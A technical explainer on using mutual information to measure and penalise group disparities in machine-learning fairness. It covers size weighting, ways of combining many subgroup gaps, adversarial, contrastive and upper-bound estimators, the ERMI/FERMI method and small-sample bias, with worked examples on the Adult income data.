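This also happens with real data. Monnier and colleagues trained a model on the Adult income data. Before they applied any penalty, its mutual information for demographic parity was 0.0037 nats, but the demographic parity gap between at least one pair of the eight subgroups was more than 0.2. The largest subgroup made up 48% of the data and the smallest about 2%. For two groups of those sizes, the gap can be as large as 0.31 when the mutual information is 0.0037 nats.

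Some disparity measures are designed to weight each gap by group size. Statistical parity subgroup fairness, proposed by Michael Kearns and others, multiplies the difference between each group's rate and the overall rate by the group's share of the population, then takes the largest result. In *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018), Foulds, Islam and colleagues object that this gives minorities less weight. Their example has a majority with a rate of 0.8 and a minority with a rate of 0.1. The values below follow from the definitions.

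| Minority's share | Gap | Size-weighted difference | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 | 0.175 | 0.275 |
| 10% | 0.7 | 0.063 | 0.100 |
| 1% | 0.7 | 0.007 | 0.011 |

As a group gets smaller, mutual information shrinks almost as fast as the size-weighted difference, so the same objection applies to it. On the Adult data, Foulds and colleagues found that the size-weighted difference tended to be larger for larger groups, so a small minority is unlikely to determine the final score, however large its gap is.

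### The gradient weights people equally

Training uses the soft version of mutual information. Its slope with respect to a person's score is the log-odds of their group's soft rate minus the log-odds of the overall soft rate, all divided by the total number of people. The group's size $n_a$ does not appear, so the penalty gives every person the same weight. A group's combined effect on the model's parameters therefore grows with its size.

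A penalty on the soft gap instead weights groups equally. Its slope is 1 with respect to the highest group rate and −1 with respect to the lowest, whatever the sizes of the two groups. The slope is therefore $1/n_a$ for each member of the group with the highest rate and $-1/n_a$ for each member of the group with the lowest.

With the earlier soft rates of 0.5 and 0.3 and groups of equal size, the slope of the mutual information with respect to the lower rate is −0.22. If the group with the lower rate is only 1% of the population, the slope is −0.0084. The slope is smaller because the group has far fewer members, even though the gradient for each member is about twice as large because the overall rate is now further from the group's own.

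This matters most when groups share parameters. For example, changing the weight on postcode may help a small group but also change many other people's scores, and the added prediction error can outweigh the small reduction in the penalty. A fully flexible model that receives the group as an input can avoid this conflict by using a different cut-off for each group. The earlier formula for these cut-offs does not include the group's size.

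A developer could raise the penalty weight to help the small group, but this also pushes the larger groups' rates harder towards the average.

### Giving every group the same weight

Zheng and Li (2022), in *InfoCensor*, propose computing mutual information as if all groups were the same size. They argue that the ordinary version can stay low when a very small group suffers severe discrimination. For $k$ groups, the equal-weight version is

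$$I_{\text{eq}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_g D(r_g \,\|\, \bar r), \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_g r_g .$$

When every group is weighted equally, the mutual information $I_{\text{eq}}$ for two groups with rates of 0.5 and 0.3 is 0.021 nats, whatever the groups' sizes. With $k$ groups, the largest gap between any two rates is at most $\sqrt{k I_{\text{eq}}}$, and no other fixed set of weights gives a tighter bound across all pairs. Zheng and Li prove a similar result, which implies that no group's rate can differ from the average by more than $\sqrt{k I_{\text{eq}}/2}$.

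The number of groups still matters. If 39 of 40 subgroups have a rate of 0.5 and the other has a rate of 0.3, the equal-weight mutual information is only 0.002 nats, because the score averages the one badly treated group with the 39 others.

The formula that Zheng and Li use in training differs slightly from their definition. It gives the groups equal weight but compares each group's rate with the rate for the whole minibatch, in which large groups count for more. Its value is never lower than $I_{\text{eq}}$ and is zero in the same cases. For rates of 0.5 and 0.3, with the second group making up 1% of the minibatch, it is 0.040 nats instead of 0.021. A developer who sets a target for the penalty needs to know which version the code computes.

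Weighting groups equally also gives each record in a small group a lot of influence. If one of two groups makes up 1% of the data, each of its members counts 99 times as much as each member of the other group, so sampling noise in the small group can have a large effect on training.

### Different ways to combine many gaps

With two groups, there is only one gap to report. With ten subgroups there are 45 pairs, and a developer has to decide how to combine them. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Base Metric*, examine the rules for doing this, which they call meta-metrics, a term from earlier work by Kristian Lum and others. They divide the calculation into three steps:

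- **Comparison.** The rule compares each group either with every other group or with the average, using differences or ratios.
- **Weighting.** This step is optional. The weights can favour large groups, which have more reliable rates, or small ones, which may be more vulnerable. They can also depend on how many sensitive attributes two subgroups have in common.
- **Aggregation.** The rule turns the gaps into one number, for example their sum, the square root of their summed squares, their maximum, or the share of them above a threshold. A more flexible option sorts the gaps by size and takes a weighted average.

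Mutual information does not fit these steps exactly, because it goes directly from the group rates to a score.

Monnier and colleagues compared four profiles, each a set of rates for four subgroups. Every profile had a lowest rate of 0.1 and a highest rate of 0.9, so the largest gap was always 0.8. Four other meta-metrics ranked the profiles in four different orders. One profile ranked first by the root of the summed squares and last by the number of pairs above a threshold.

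Profiles of this kind can be worked through by hand. The scores below assume that the four subgroups are the same size.

| Subgroup rates | Largest gap | Largest distance from average | Root of summed squared gaps | Pairs more than 0.2 apart | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.13 | 5 of 6 | 0.184 |
| 0.1, 0.35, 0.65, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.21 | 6 of 6 | 0.207 |
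| 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.39 | 3 of 6 | 0.286 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.60 | 4 of 6 | 0.368 |

Mutual information ranks these profiles in the same order as the squared gaps do. For small differences it is approximately

$$I \approx \frac{1}{2r(1-r)}\sum_g p_g (r_g - r)^2,$$

which is the variance of the group rates divided by $2r(1-r)$. The agreement depends on the equal sizes. If the disadvantaged subgroup in the third row makes up only 1% of the population, mutual information falls from 0.286 to 0.017 nats, and that profile looks by far the fairest of the four.

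The choice of meta-metric also changed which trained model ranked fairest. Monnier and colleagues trained seven standard classifiers on the Adult data with default settings, and compared equal opportunity across ten subgroups defined by sex and race. Every model was the fairest under at least one meta-metric. A support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel was the fairest by both mutual information and the largest gap, but the most biased by every threshold count. A decision tree did badly on the measures that add up gaps, but had the smallest share of pairs more than 0.2 apart.

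In this experiment, choosing a model by mutual information or by the largest gap gave the same result. But the experiment used only one dataset, and equal opportunity uses only the people who actually earn more than $50,000, so some subgroup rates may be based on very few people.

For a broader comparison, the researchers drew 1,000 random sets of rates for four subgroups and another 1,000 for eight. They ranked the sets in each collection by several meta-metrics and measured how closely the rankings agreed using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

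| Subgroups | Rank correlation between meta-metrics | Pairs in the same order, if there are no ties |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 to 0.87 | 87% to 94% |
| 8 | 0.49 to 0.79 | 75% to 90% |

Agreement generally kept falling as the number of subgroups rose to 20, with some exceptions. In the most extreme case, two meta-metrics ranked the same set of rates 853 positions apart out of 1,000. One summed the distances from the average and the other took the largest distance. The simulation varied the rates, but the paper does not describe varying the group sizes. Varying them could make mutual information diverge further from the largest gap.

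### The case for the largest gap and the case against it

*Beyond Base Metric* finds that most work on intersectional fairness reports the largest gap between groups, often without explaining why. For example, *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* (2026) uses the largest gap between any two groups for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds.

A limit on the largest gap has the advantage of applying to every pair of groups. If the largest gap is 0.05, no two groups differ by more than that, regardless of their sizes. Foulds and colleagues argue that a definition of fairness should protect minorities because they are often particularly affected by discrimination. Their measure, differential fairness, also describes the worst case, but with a ratio instead of a gap. It is the logarithm of the largest ratio between any two groups' probabilities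 of the same outcome. For rates of 0.8 and 0.1, it is $\ln 8$, or 2.08, whatever the minority's share.

A worst-case measure can also be better suited to the kind of harm involved. For a tool that predicts reoffending, Monnier and colleagues suggest comparing false positive rates and concentrating on large gaps, since the main concern is that one subgroup faces a much higher risk of wrongful imprisonment. For income predictions on the Adult data, they suggest adding up the gaps between all pairs of subgroups, because the concern is widespread inequality. The largest gap would not change if most subgroups improved but the two extremes stayed the same.

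A stronger objection is that very small groups can dominate the maximum. *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (2026) illustrates this with a subgroup of one person. In a classifier, that subgroup's acceptance rate is either 0 or 1, so if the overall rate is 0.5, the difference is always 0.5. To prevent this, the paper multiplies each subgroup's difference by the subgroup's share of the population. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) makes a similar point, that unweighted differences treat a subgroup of 10 people the same as one of 10,000. It also quotes a warning that size weights may fail to protect small subgroups, and proposes statistical tests instead.

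Weighting groups by size is easier to defend when the auditor has only a sample. According to *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), data on intersectional groups are often too limited to verify that a model is fair. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) addresses this in training by using a likelihood-ratio statistic, a standard measure of the evidence that two rates differ, to choose which subgroups' gaps to penalise. This statistic equals $2n$ times the mutual information between the decision and membership of the subgroup.

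For acceptance rates of 0.5 and 0.3, with the second group at 1%, the statistic is about 16 in a sample of 10,000 people and 1.6 in a sample of 1,000. The cut-off for significance at the 5% level is 3.84, so the gap is significant only in the larger sample. For a given sample size, mutual information therefore ranks gaps by the strength of the evidence for them, and this ranking can differ greatly from a ranking by size.

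This defence fails when the auditor has data on the whole population, because even a small group's rate is then exact. The remaining argument is that a disparity matters less ethically if it affects fewer people. Foulds and colleagues note that total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, could justify improving outcomes for a large group at the expense of smaller ones. They object that it can justify a situation in which many people have low welfare.

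*Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (2022) argues that a limit on size-weighted unfairness is hard for a decision-maker to interpret. It argues for a compromise in which the developer sets the share of the population that may face a larger difference. Pereira and colleagues minimise the loss of the worst-off group instead of a gap between groups, a min-max approach they associate with the philosopher John Rawls. This approach is also independent of group size, but unlike a gap measure, it doesn't reward a model for making a better-off group worse off.

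### A comparison on 20 groups

In *MIFair*, Monnier and colleagues compared their mutual-information penalty with a method by Jaewoong Cho, Gyeongjo Hwang and Changho Suh that uses kernel density estimation to work on the gaps themselves. They used the Adult data with 20 groups based on sex and race. The second method aims to reduce a summed gap,

$$\sum_g |r_g - r|,$$

which counts all groups equally. The table shows the results at 0.9 of the maximum penalty weight. The last row is a classifier that rejects everyone, which is right about 75% of the time because about three quarters of the people in the data have low incomes.

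| Model | Accuracy | Summed gap | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.846 | 1.10 | 0.0283 |
| Mutual-information penalty | 0.788 | 0.191 | 0.0045 |
| Kernel-density method | 0.602 | 0.081 | 0.0054 |
| Reject everyone | about 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

Each method did better on the measure it was designed to reduce. Monnier and colleagues conclude that the two measures capture bias differently, and that comparing the methods on only one measure would favour the method designed to reduce it.

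The summed gap also limits the largest gap between any two groups, because two groups cannot be further apart than the sum of their distances from the overall rate. The largest gap was therefore at most 0.191 with the mutual-information penalty and 0.081 with the kernel-density method. Mutual information gives a much weaker limit. A mutual information of 0.0045 nats would allow a gap of 0.3 even if all 20 groups were the same size, and the limit is looser when the sizes differ.

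However, the comparison is weak evidence about the kernel-density method. Its accuracy of 0.602 is far below that of rejecting everyone, which leaves no gap. At 0.75 of the maximum weight, its accuracy was 0.676, still below that baseline, while accuracy was 0.827 with the mutual-information penalty, with a summed gap of 0.541. Better settings for the kernel-density method might have given a very different result.

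Some of the published mutual information values are also doubtful. At half the maximum weight, the kernel-density method has a reported summed gap of 0.021 and a reported mutual information of 0.32 nats. The same predictions cannot produce both, because a summed gap of 0.021 limits mutual information to about 0.008 nats.

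## How is mutual information estimated when it cannot be counted?

Some developers train a second model, often a classifier that predicts each person's group, and base the estimate on how well it predicts. Others bound mutual information with a simpler formula or replace it with a measure that is easier to optimise. Most estimates from a second model are lower bounds, but a penalty needs an upper bound, because training can bring a lower bound to zero while the dependence remains.

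### Counting fails for continuous values and representations

Counting works when the table of groups and decisions has few cells, such as the 80 cells for 40 subgroups and a yes-or-no decision. But an insurance premium can take thousands of values, and so can a sensitive attribute such as age in days. If a neural network represents each applicant as eight numbers, and a developer divides the range of each number into ten bins, the table has 100 million cells for every group. *Beyond Maximum Likelihood* (2014) shows that for two variables with $m$ possible values each, counting needs on the order of $m^2$ samples, about as many as the table has cells.

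With so many cells, hardly any two people share one. Nearly every occupied cell then contains members of only one group, so the representation appears to identify everybody's group. For two equal groups, the count gives almost 0.693 nats, the maximum, even if the eight numbers are pure noise. Wider bins lower the estimate, but the result then depends on the number of bins, as Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2023) point out in *Invariant Representations with Stochastically Quantized Neural Networks*. A small change to the representation also usually moves nobody across a bin edge, so the count has the same zero gradient as a thresholded decision.

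In a network without randomness, if the inputs $X$ can be recovered exactly from the representation $Z$, then $I(Z;G)$ equals $I(X;G)$ whatever the network's parameters are, so training cannot lower it. With a finite number of groups $k$, $I(Z;G)$ is at most $\ln k$, so Cerrato and colleagues cannot be right to describe it as infinite in such networks. Many methods add random noise to the representation so that moving the groups' values closer together removes information.

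### Penalising a representation limits every later classifier

A data owner might release representations instead of raw records and let other firms build their own classifiers on them. By the data-processing inequality, a decision computed from $Z$ alone contains no more information about the group than $Z$ does. The earlier limit on the gap therefore holds for every classifier built on $Z$ alone, with $I(Z;G)$ in place of $I(\hat{Y};G)$. If the two groups are equal in size and $I(Z;G)$ is 0.001 nats, no such classifier can have an acceptance gap above 0.045. The limit applies to hard decisions too, because the inequality covers thresholding, whereas a penalty on average scores does not guarantee a small gap after thresholding.

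The guarantee no longer holds if a firm adds other inputs, such as the applicant's postcode. The guarantee also requires the true value of $I(Z;G)$ or an upper bound on it.

Low mutual information does not rule out bad-faith parity, in which a firm picks qualified people from one group and random people from the other, although Gupta and colleagues argue that it rules this out too. A firm that sees only $Z$ cannot do this deliberately, but the encoder, the network that produces $Z$, can cause the same result. Suppose half of each group is qualified. The encoder outputs 1 for qualified members of group A, 0 for unqualified members of group A, and 0 or 1 with equal probability for every member of group B. Half of each group gets a 1, so $I(Z;G)$ is zero. A firm that accepts the 1s takes every qualified member of A but only half of the qualified members of B.

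### A classifier that predicts the group

Let $q(g \mid z)$ be any classifier's estimate of the probability that a person with representation $z$ belongs to group $g$. Then

$$I(Z;G) = H(G) + \mathbb{E}\big[\ln q(G \mid Z)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D\big(P(G \mid Z)\,\|\,q(G \mid Z)\big)\big].$$

The first two terms are the entropy of the groups minus the classifier's cross-entropy loss. The last term is the divergence between the true group probabilities and the classifier's estimates. This divergence cannot be negative, so the first two terms are a lower bound on the mutual information, and the bound is exact if the classifier gives the true probabilities. *FR-Train* (2020) proves this equality for a classifier's predictions and uses it to train for demographic parity.

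Training adjusts the group-guessing classifier, or adversary, to raise the estimate, and the main model to lower it while still predicting the outcome. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015) is an early example of this method applied to representations. Its algorithm alternates between updating the adversary and updating the other networks, which encode the inputs, reconstruct them and predict the label.

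Kang and colleagues keep the divergence term and estimate it from how easily real groups can be told apart from groups drawn from $q$. In principle this makes the expression exact again, but it adds another quantity to learn.

### A weak adversary can leave the dependence untouched

Suppose the representation is a single number and the two groups are the same size. Half of group A has $z = -1$, the other half has $z = 1$, and everyone in group B has $z = 0$. The value of $z$ determines the group, so $I(Z;G)$ is 0.693 nats.

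Suppose the adversary is a logistic regression on $z$. A positive weight improves its predictions for members of A at 1 and worsens them equally for those at −1, so its best weight is zero. It then gives everyone a probability of 1/2, its loss is 0.693 and the estimate is exactly 0. Because its output does not depend on $z$, the penalty has no gradient with respect to the representation, and training does not change it. Yet a later classifier that accepts people with $z^2$ above 0.5 accepts all of A and none of B.

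Larger adversaries can fail in the same way on more complicated patterns. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) trained features against one family of adversaries and attacked them with another. The attackers reached an AUC of 0.857, meaning they ranked a random member of one group above a random member of the other 85.7% of the time, where chance is 50%. In most cases, attackers recovered the least from features trained against their own family.

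An adversary can also fail to learn even when it has enough capacity to predict the protected attribute. Gupta and colleagues examined two adversarial methods whose developers had reported removing nearly all information about sex from the Adult income data. A new classifier with the adversary's architecture could not predict sex from the raw representations, but one trained on representations scaled to give each feature a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 could. Adding a similar rescaling step to the adversary during training made little difference.

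The effect of scale is easy to reproduce. Suppose group A is at 0.001 and group B is at −0.001, and a logistic adversary starts from a weight of zero and trains with a step size of 0.1. After 1,000 steps, its weight is only 0.05 and its estimate of the mutual information is about 0.00002 nats. If the groups are rescaled to 1 and −1, the estimate after 1,000 steps is 0.68 nats.

The main model can also lower the estimate without removing group information, by changing its encoding faster than the adversary adapts. Suppose the adversary gives a probability of 0.99 to group A for positive values and to group B for negative ones. If the encoder swaps the two groups' positions, the estimate falls to 0.693 + ln 0.01, or −3.9 nats, although the groups are as separable as before. The larger the penalty weight, the more such a swap reduces the training loss. In experiments on text, *A Novel Estimator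 of Mutual Information for Learning to Disentangle Textual Representations* (2021) found that a classifier trained with an adversarial loss degenerated at penalty weights above 5. The paper's own estimates, based on the Kullback-Leibler and Rényi divergences, did not have this problem.

A developer should therefore test a finished representation by training several new classifiers of different types to predict the group from it. If any of them succeeds, the representation still contains information about the group, but it may contain some even if they all fail, because each classifier gives only a lower bound on the mutual information.

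### Neural and contrastive lower bounds

The Mutual Information Neural Estimator (MINE), which Belghazi and others introduced in 2018, replaces the group-guessing classifier with a network $f$ that scores pairs. It rests on an inequality by Donsker and Varadhan:

$$I(Z;G) \ge \mathbb{E}_{P(z,g)}\big[f(z,g)\big] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{P(z)P(g)}\big[e^{f(z,g)}\big].$$

The first average is over real pairs of representation and group. The second is over mismatched pairs, which the developer gets by shuffling the group labels. Training adjusts $f$ to make the right-hand side as large as possible. The best $f$ is the logarithm of the ratio in the mutual information formula. For the eight applicants' decisions, this $f$ gives the exact value, 0.131 nats. Halving all its scores gives 0.100, and a network that has learned nothing gives 0.

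MINE does not need a list of groups, so it can handle age as a continuous number. *Learning Fair Models without Sensitive Attributes* (2022) applies MINE where the groups are unknown. The method infers hidden variables that stand for the missing attributes, and adds MINE's estimate of mutual information to its training loss to keep these hidden variables independent of another set of variables.

When used as a penalty, MINE has the same weakness as an adversary. Kang and colleagues note that it needs a well-trained estimator in every epoch of the main training, and that a badly initialised estimator can lead the adversarial training to a poor solution.

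Contrastive estimators turn the task into a multiple-choice question. The best-known, InfoNCE, draws $K$ matched pairs of representation and input, and $f$ has to identify which of the $K$ inputs belongs to a given representation:

$$I(Z;X) \ge \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{e^{f(z_1,x_1)}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f(z_1,x_j)}}\right].$$

The numerator is also one of the $K$ terms in the sum, so the fraction cannot exceed $K$ and the estimate cannot exceed $\ln K$. With 64 candidates, the limit is 4.16 nats. *Tight Mutual Information Estimation With Contrastive Fenchel-Legendre Optimization* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2021) explains that InfoNCE is stable but needs large minibatches, while the variance of several alternatives, including the Donsker-Varadhan estimator, grows exponentially with the true mutual information. The paper's estimator, FLO, learns a second function in place of the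 sum over candidates. FLO's maximum equals the true mutual information at any minibatch size.

### Large values are hard to certify from samples

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that the difficulty with large values affects any method that computes a lower bound from $N$ samples and is right at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. For $N \ge 50$, the bound is at most $2 \ln N + 5$ with probability at least 0.96. The number of samples needed to certify a large value therefore grows exponentially with that value, as *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) also concludes.

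Rare events make MINE's formula hard to estimate from samples. Suppose $f$ is 20 on all real pairs, and on mismatched pairs it is 20 with probability 1/1,000 and otherwise 0. The formula's true value is about 6.9. But a sample of 1,000 mismatched pairs has a 37% chance of including none where $f$ is 20, and the estimate is then 20. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples. The number needed grows exponentially with the range of the network's output.

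These limits matter less for group fairness, because mutual information with a group label is at most 0.693 nats for two groups and 3.7 for 40, well below the theorem's ceiling of 23.4 nats for 10,000 samples. Ordinary sampling noise is the main obstacle in a fairness audit, which has to distinguish 0.001 nats from 0. Large values arise when the sensitive attribute is continuous, or when a method estimates how much a representation reveals about all of a person's inputs.

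### Upper bounds

Minimising an upper bound is safe, because the true value must fall once the bound is low enough. Since $Z$ depends on the group only through the inputs $X$, one such bound is

$$I(Z;G) \le I(Z;X) \le \mathbb{E}\big[D\big(P(Z \mid X)\,\|\,r(Z)\big)\big],$$

where $r$ is any fixed distribution. Developers usually choose a standard normal distribution for $r$ and let the encoder output a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each feature. The divergence for one feature is then $\tfrac12(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln\sigma^2)$, which needs no adversary.

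The bound is loose because it includes all the information about a person, even the useful part. If a representation records only whether an applicant owns a home, and half of each group owns one, then $I(Z;X)$ is 0.693 nats and $I(Z;G)$ is 0. The penalty would still push the encoder to erase home ownership.

Gupta and colleagues subtract the harmless part. The chain rule gives

$$I(Z;G) = I(Z;X) - I(Z;X \mid G),$$

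where the last term is what the representation reveals about people's inputs within each group. An upper bound on $I(Z;G)$ needs an upper bound on the first term, which the formula with $r$ provides, and a lower bound on the second. A lower bound is now the right tool, and they use a contrastive one in which all candidates come from the same group.

The contrastive ceiling is still a problem. If a minibatch contains 64 members of a group, the estimate for that group cannot exceed 4.16 nats. If the representation holds 6 nats about inputs within each group, the upper bound on $I(Z;G)$ is at least 1.84 nats. With two groups, this bound is useless as a certificate because $I(Z;G)$ cannot exceed 0.693 nats anyway. The ceiling is lower for small groups because they have fewer candidates.

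Gupta and colleagues also doubled the weight of the subtracted term in their main experiments because this worked better. The penalty then targets $I(Z;G) - I(Z;X \mid G)$, which is no longer an upper bound on $I(Z;G)$. Their theorem about later classifiers still holds, but a low penalty does not show that the theorem's condition is met.

Other methods bound the subtracted term with a decoder, a network that reconstructs the inputs from the representation and the group. Because the decoder receives the group directly, storing it in the representation does not improve the reconstruction. The bound includes $H(X \mid G)$, which is generally unknown but stays constant during training, so developers can minimise the bound without knowing the value of this term. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019) describes work that penalises mutual information this way and found adversarial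 training unnecessary and sometimes counter-productive.

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues use a similar design. In their privacy experiment on the Adult data, a random forest guessed people's sex from the representations with 60% to 64% accuracy, below the 67% it would get by always guessing the larger group. With representations from two earlier variational methods, its accuracy was 79% to 95%. They attribute the higher accuracy to the earlier methods' encoders, which receive the sensitive attribute as an input.

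Cerrato and colleagues avoid bounds on continuous features by using neurons that switch on at random, with a probability that the network computes. For a single neuron, the mutual information with the group has the same form as the soft penalty on a yes-or-no decision. They minimise the sum over all neurons in a layer and state that this sum is never below the layer's mutual information, but two neurons are enough for a counterexample. In group A, the neurons are either both on or both off, with equal probability, and in group B exactly one is on, with each equally likely to be the one. Each neuron is on half the time in both groups, so the sum is 0, but the pair reveals the group completely. The sum is an upper bound if the neurons are independent within each group, which training does not ensure. They also tested a version that counts the on-off patterns of the whole layer.

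### A test with several later classifiers

Gupta and colleagues compared their method with five others on the Adult data, with sex as the sensitive attribute, using about 30,000 records for training and 15,000 for testing. Each method compressed a person's record into eight numbers. The researchers then trained ordinary classifiers five times each to predict income from these numbers, and recorded the average accuracy and the largest acceptance gap.

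To summarise results across penalty weights, they computed the area covered by the combinations of accuracy and gap that a method can achieve, as a share of the largest possible area. A larger share is better.

| Method | Approach | Logistic regression | Small neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | contrastive | 0.309 | 0.307 | 0.303 |
| MIFR | upper bound and adversary | 0.221 | 0.251 | 0.231 |
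| CVIB | upper bound with decoder | 0.192 | 0.182 | 0.166 |
| LAFTR | adversary | 0.235 | 0.155 | 0.089 |
| MaxEnt-ARL | adversary | 0.180 | 0.144 | 0.110 |
| Adversarial Forgetting | adversary | 0.092 | 0.087 | 0.025 |

All three purely adversarial methods did much worse when the later classifier was a random forest, as expected from the weak-adversary argument. The contrastive method's score barely changed with the random forest but fell to 0.246 with a two-layer network. It also had the best score on a health dataset with nine age groups, 0.319 with the small network compared with 0.202 for the next best method. The contrastive method's developers ran the comparison and set the method's extra weight after seeing what worked. The adversarial methods' sensitivity to the later classifier is therefore stronger evidence than the exact ranking.

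### The exponential Rényi measure

When the penalty applies to predictions and the groups are discrete, the problem is usually the minibatches. Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021), in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, replace mutual information with a measure that they call exponential Rényi mutual information (ERMI):

$$D_R(\hat{Y};G) = \sum_{g,y} \frac{P(g,y)^2}{P(g)\,P(y)} - 1.$$

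It drops the logarithm. Like mutual information, it is zero exactly when demographic parity holds, and it is never smaller than mutual information. For the eight applicants' hard decisions it is 0.25, while mutual information is 0.131 nats.

For a yes-or-no decision, ERMI equals the size-weighted variance of the group rates divided by $r(1-r)$, where $r$ is the overall rate. It therefore also understates disparities that affect small groups. In the earlier example with acceptance rates of 50% and 30%, ERMI falls from 0.042 when the groups are equal in size to 0.0016 when the second group is 1% of the population. Lowy and colleagues emphasise that a low ERMI guarantees low values of other fairness measures, including the largest gap, but this guarantee weakens as the smallest group shrinks.

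The advantage of ERMI lies in its gradients. For any numbers $a$ and $b > 0$, $a^2/b$ is the maximum of $2wa - w^2b$ over $w$. Applying this to each term gives

$$\frac{P(g,y)^2}{P(g)\,P(y)} = \max_w \left[\frac{2w\,P(g,y)}{\sqrt{P(g)}} - w^2 P(y)\right].$$

The group shares $P(g)$ come from one count of the full dataset. The other two probabilities are averages over people, so for a fixed $w$ the bracket is an average too. A random minibatch, even one containing a single person, therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the bracket's gradient.

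For the eight applicants, split into the same two minibatches as before, computing ERMI from the scores in each minibatch and averaging gives 0.163, while the value on the full data is 0.046. If every $w$ is instead fixed at its best value for the full data, the average over the two minibatches is exactly 0.046.

The algorithm, FERMI, keeps one $w$ for every combination of group and outcome, so 40 subgroups and a yes-or-no decision require 80 numbers. Each step moves the model's parameters down the gradient and the $w$ values up it. Lowy and colleagues prove that, with any minibatch size, the algorithm reaches a point where the expected size of the gradient is at most $\epsilon$. The number of gradient evaluations this takes is proportional to $1/\epsilon^5$, so halving $\epsilon$ can take 32 times as many. The proof assumes that the model never gives any outcome an average probability close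 to zero. Training is then guaranteed to settle, though the resulting model may not be the best one.

An adversary's loss is also an average over people, so mutual information can have unbiased gradients too if the adversary is held fixed. In their comparison table, Lowy and colleagues list a 2020 mutual-information method by Jaewoong Cho, Gyeongjo Hwang and Changho Suh as having this property, but they list no convergence guarantee for it. FERMI's convergence can be proved because its inner problem is a quadratic with a single maximum.

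Lowy and colleagues trained logistic regression on the Adult data with minibatches of 1 to 64 people. As a baseline, they randomly replaced a share of an ordinary model's predictions with the majority label. With one person per minibatch, none of the methods competing with FERMI beat this baseline. FERMI almost matched its results on the full dataset with only four people per minibatch.

They also ran an experiment with 60,000 images of handwritten digits, coloured so that the colour revealed the digit, and treated colour as the sensitive attribute. The test images were black and white, so a model that relied on colour would fail. Without a penalty the test error was about 80%, and FERMI reduced it to about 30%. With minibatches of 64, FERMI outperformed the three other methods by more than 20%, and it also outperformed them when they used minibatches of over 1,000.

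### Regression, maximal correlation and kernels

For predictions such as insurance premiums, equal group averages are not enough. If everyone in group A pays 400 and half of group B pays 200 and the other half 600, the averages match but the treatment differs. Steinberg, Reid and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Fair Regression via Efficient Approximations of Mutual Information*, use a classifier $\rho(g \mid s)$ that predicts the group from the premium or other output $s$:

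$$I(S;G) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\frac{\rho(g_i \mid s_i)}{n_{g_i}/n}.$$

For equalised odds, the classifier also receives the true outcome. Fitting the classifier by least squares gives an exact solution, which avoids retraining an adversary at every step. The classifier is therefore always fitted to the current main model, but it can still be too simple. If its only inputs are a constant and the premium, it cannot detect the difference in the example. Adding the squared premium as an input allows it to.

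Maximal correlation, also called Rényi correlation, is the highest correlation two variables can have after each is transformed. It is zero only if the variables are independent. In the weak-adversary example, the ordinary correlation between $z$ and the group is 0, but squaring $z$ raises it to 1. For a yes-or-no decision and two groups, ERMI is the square of the maximal correlation. Some of FERMI's competitors in the Adult tests therefore had the same goal, and FERMI outperformed them because of its better training procedure rather than its measure of fairness.

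Kernel measures need no adversary. The maximum mean discrepancy, which the variational fair autoencoder uses as a penalty, compares how similar people are within groups and across them:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(a,a') + \mathbb{E}\,k(b,b') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(a,b),$$

where $a$ and $a'$ are random members of one group, $b$ and $b'$ of the other, and $k$ is a similarity that falls with distance. With the kernel $k = e^{-d^2/2}$ for distance $d$, the weak-adversary example has a value of 0.35, so the penalty detects the dependence that logistic regression missed. But if the developer makes the kernel ten times wider, the value drops to 0.00007 and the penalty has almost no effect.

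## Does fairness measured on a small sample hold for new data?

Fairness measured on a small sample often does not hold for new data, and the sample can overstate or understate the disparity. Chance differences between small groups inflate both the measured mutual information and the largest gap between groups, which makes a fair classifier look unfair. A model can also have a smaller gap on the sample it was trained on than on new people.

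### Counting overstates mutual information

Suppose a classifier accepts half of every group, so the true mutual information between its decisions and group membership is zero. A minibatch of 256 people from 20 equally large groups contains about 13 people from each. By chance, the classifier may accept nine people from one group and four from another, and the mutual information estimated from the minibatch is then positive.

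The average size of this error follows from the earlier approximation for small differences, the size-weighted variance of the group rates divided by $2r(1-r)$. If all groups have the same true rate, the squared chance error in a group's rate averages $r(1-r)/n_g$. Multiplying by the group's share $n_g/n$ gives $r(1-r)/n$, whatever the group's size. The $k$ groups together would contribute $k$ times this amount, but the overall rate comes from the same data and absorbs one of the $k$ contributions. The average is therefore

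$$\mathbb{E}[I] \approx \frac{k-1}{2n}.$$

With 20 groups and a minibatch of 256, a perfectly fair classifier would have an estimated mutual information of 0.037 nats on average, and more than 0.059 in about one minibatch in 20. On 20 subgroups of the Adult income data, Monnier and colleagues measured only 0.028 nats for a model trained without any penalty. The perfectly fair classifier would therefore look less fair in an average minibatch than this model did in their evaluation.

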